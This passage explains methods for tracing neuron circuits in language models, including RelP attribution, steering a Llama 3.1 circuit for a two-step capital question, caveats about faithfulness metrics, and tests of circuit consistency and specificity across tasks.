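A circuit also needs connections between neurons. The score of the connection from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ is the share of $t$'s activation that comes from $s$, multiplied by $t$'s own score. For example, if $s$ contributes 0.6 to $t$'s activation of 2, its share is 30%. If $t$'s score is 0.5 logits, the connection's score is 30% of that, or 0.15 logits.

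They compared three ways of computing these scores among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. RelP worked best when they blocked gradients through the intervening MLP layers, so that each connection's score measured only a direct effect. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, which is far too many for a person to read, even though the list of neurons is short.

### Steering a traced circuit

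To see whether neuron circuits have a readable structure, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Using neuron descriptions written by a language model, they picked 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

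They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, usually in the way their labels suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. The group labelled "state" did not change the top answer.

The researchers chose the neurons and the multiplier for each group by hand, so this is better evidence that the chosen neurons matter than that the six groups form the whole mechanism. A more systematic test varied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions. This could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

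These changes are often too large for a linear map to predict their effects accurately. But the map is only needed to find the neurons, because the original model then computes the effect of steering them.

### Why a rough estimate can select a good circuit

Faithfulness tests also use the original model. They ablate the units outside the circuit, recompute every nonlinearity and measure the output. The scores are used only to rank the units, so a method could estimate every effect at a tenth of its real size and still select the same circuit as perfect estimates would.

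High faithfulness is evidence about the selected units, and only indirectly about the linear map that selected them. It can also hide errors on individual prompts, because the usual formula averages the metric over prompts before dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and ablating everything brings it to 0. A circuit with logit differences of 8 and 0 has a faithfulness of 1, although it recovers none of the logit difference on the second prompt.

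The *MIB* benchmark's averages for Llama 3.1 combine five tasks, and the methods' ranking varied from task to task. Here are the distances from perfect faithfulness that Arora and colleagues report for each task; lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients over inputs | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
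| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Random circuits scored about 0.74, so all three methods found useful connections. The rounded scores average 0.080 for attribution patching and 0.084 for RelP, so RelP at best ties with attribution patching, even though Arora and colleagues report the best of several RelP variants. They nevertheless describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark. The advantage of frozen gates in their neuron experiments may not carry over to circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers.

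### Does a circuit describe the task?

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test without describing how the model generally performs the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests two further properties. A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task use mostly the same units, and it is specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

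The study traced 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. An example's circuit is its top-scoring 10% of units, and a task's circuit is the set of units found in at least half of its examples' circuits. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The extra damage is how much further accuracy fell, on average, when the researchers removed the task's own circuit instead of another task's.

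| Units | Method | Reuse | Extra damage to own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. These layers probably perform computations that every task needs. Neuron circuits were not consistent, but they were specific to their tasks except in the indirect-object task, where removing the circuit had no effect on accuracy.

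The low reuse of neurons may be compatible with the circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. In these models, 10% of the neurons is 23,000 to 35,000, so even 4% reuse means an example shares around a thousand neurons with the task's circuit. The agreement sentences also follow fixed templates, in which the same position always has the same role. A few hundred shared neurons could control such a narrow task while each example also uses thousands of others. Still, neurons had much lower reuse than heads and MLP layers at every circuit size in the study, down to 1% of units.

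Learned features don't seem to solve this problem. In Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example of how a circuit from one prompt can be too narrow. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then tested the graph's most influential features on other starting years.

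One feature in the graph promoted years after about 12 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. When the starting year is 1711, this looks like a comparison between the two years. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. Earlier work chose neurons using many prompts and found ones that tracked the starting year more closely. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from several prompts might remove some of the distracting features.

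### Location and mechanism

Linear circuits are easiest to justify when they are used to trace where a contribution came from. On a given prompt, each gate has a particular value, so holding it fixed is a reasonable way to divide the model's output into contributions. The resulting list of neurons is short enough to test, and ablation and steering have shown that such neurons can control the model's answers. This may be enough for someone who wants to change a behaviour or find where to look next.

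The objection to these circuits is that they can show what contributed to an output without explaining the mechanism that produced it. Freezing the gates fixes which neurons are on, so the circuit can leave out whatever switched them on, as in the example of the head that detects French. A graph of active features also leaves out features that have been suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that make the model decline to answer, and features for familiar names that suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a famous person, we need to know why the features that make it decline are inactive, but inactive features don't appear in the graph by default.

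This objection doesn't rule out every use of linear maps. With the normalization divisor fixed, a neuron's pre-activation is an exact sum of contributions from earlier components. We can therefore attribute the pre-activation instead of the output to find what set a gate, then apply the real activation function to find the effect. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has gate pre-activation $g = 3$, with 4 coming from one attention head and −1 from everything else. Without the head, $g$ would be −1, and $\phi(g)$ would fall from 2.86 to −0.27. Attribution graphs similarly end each edge at a feature's pre-activation.

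However, this only works one step at a time. The change in $\phi(g)$ alters the inputs of later neurons, which may also switch on or off, and computing all of these changes requires rerunning the model.

The circuit also doesn't explain why the attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which the model answered correctly with option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Much of that computation determined which tokens the heads attended to, and the method had frozen those attention patterns before tracing.
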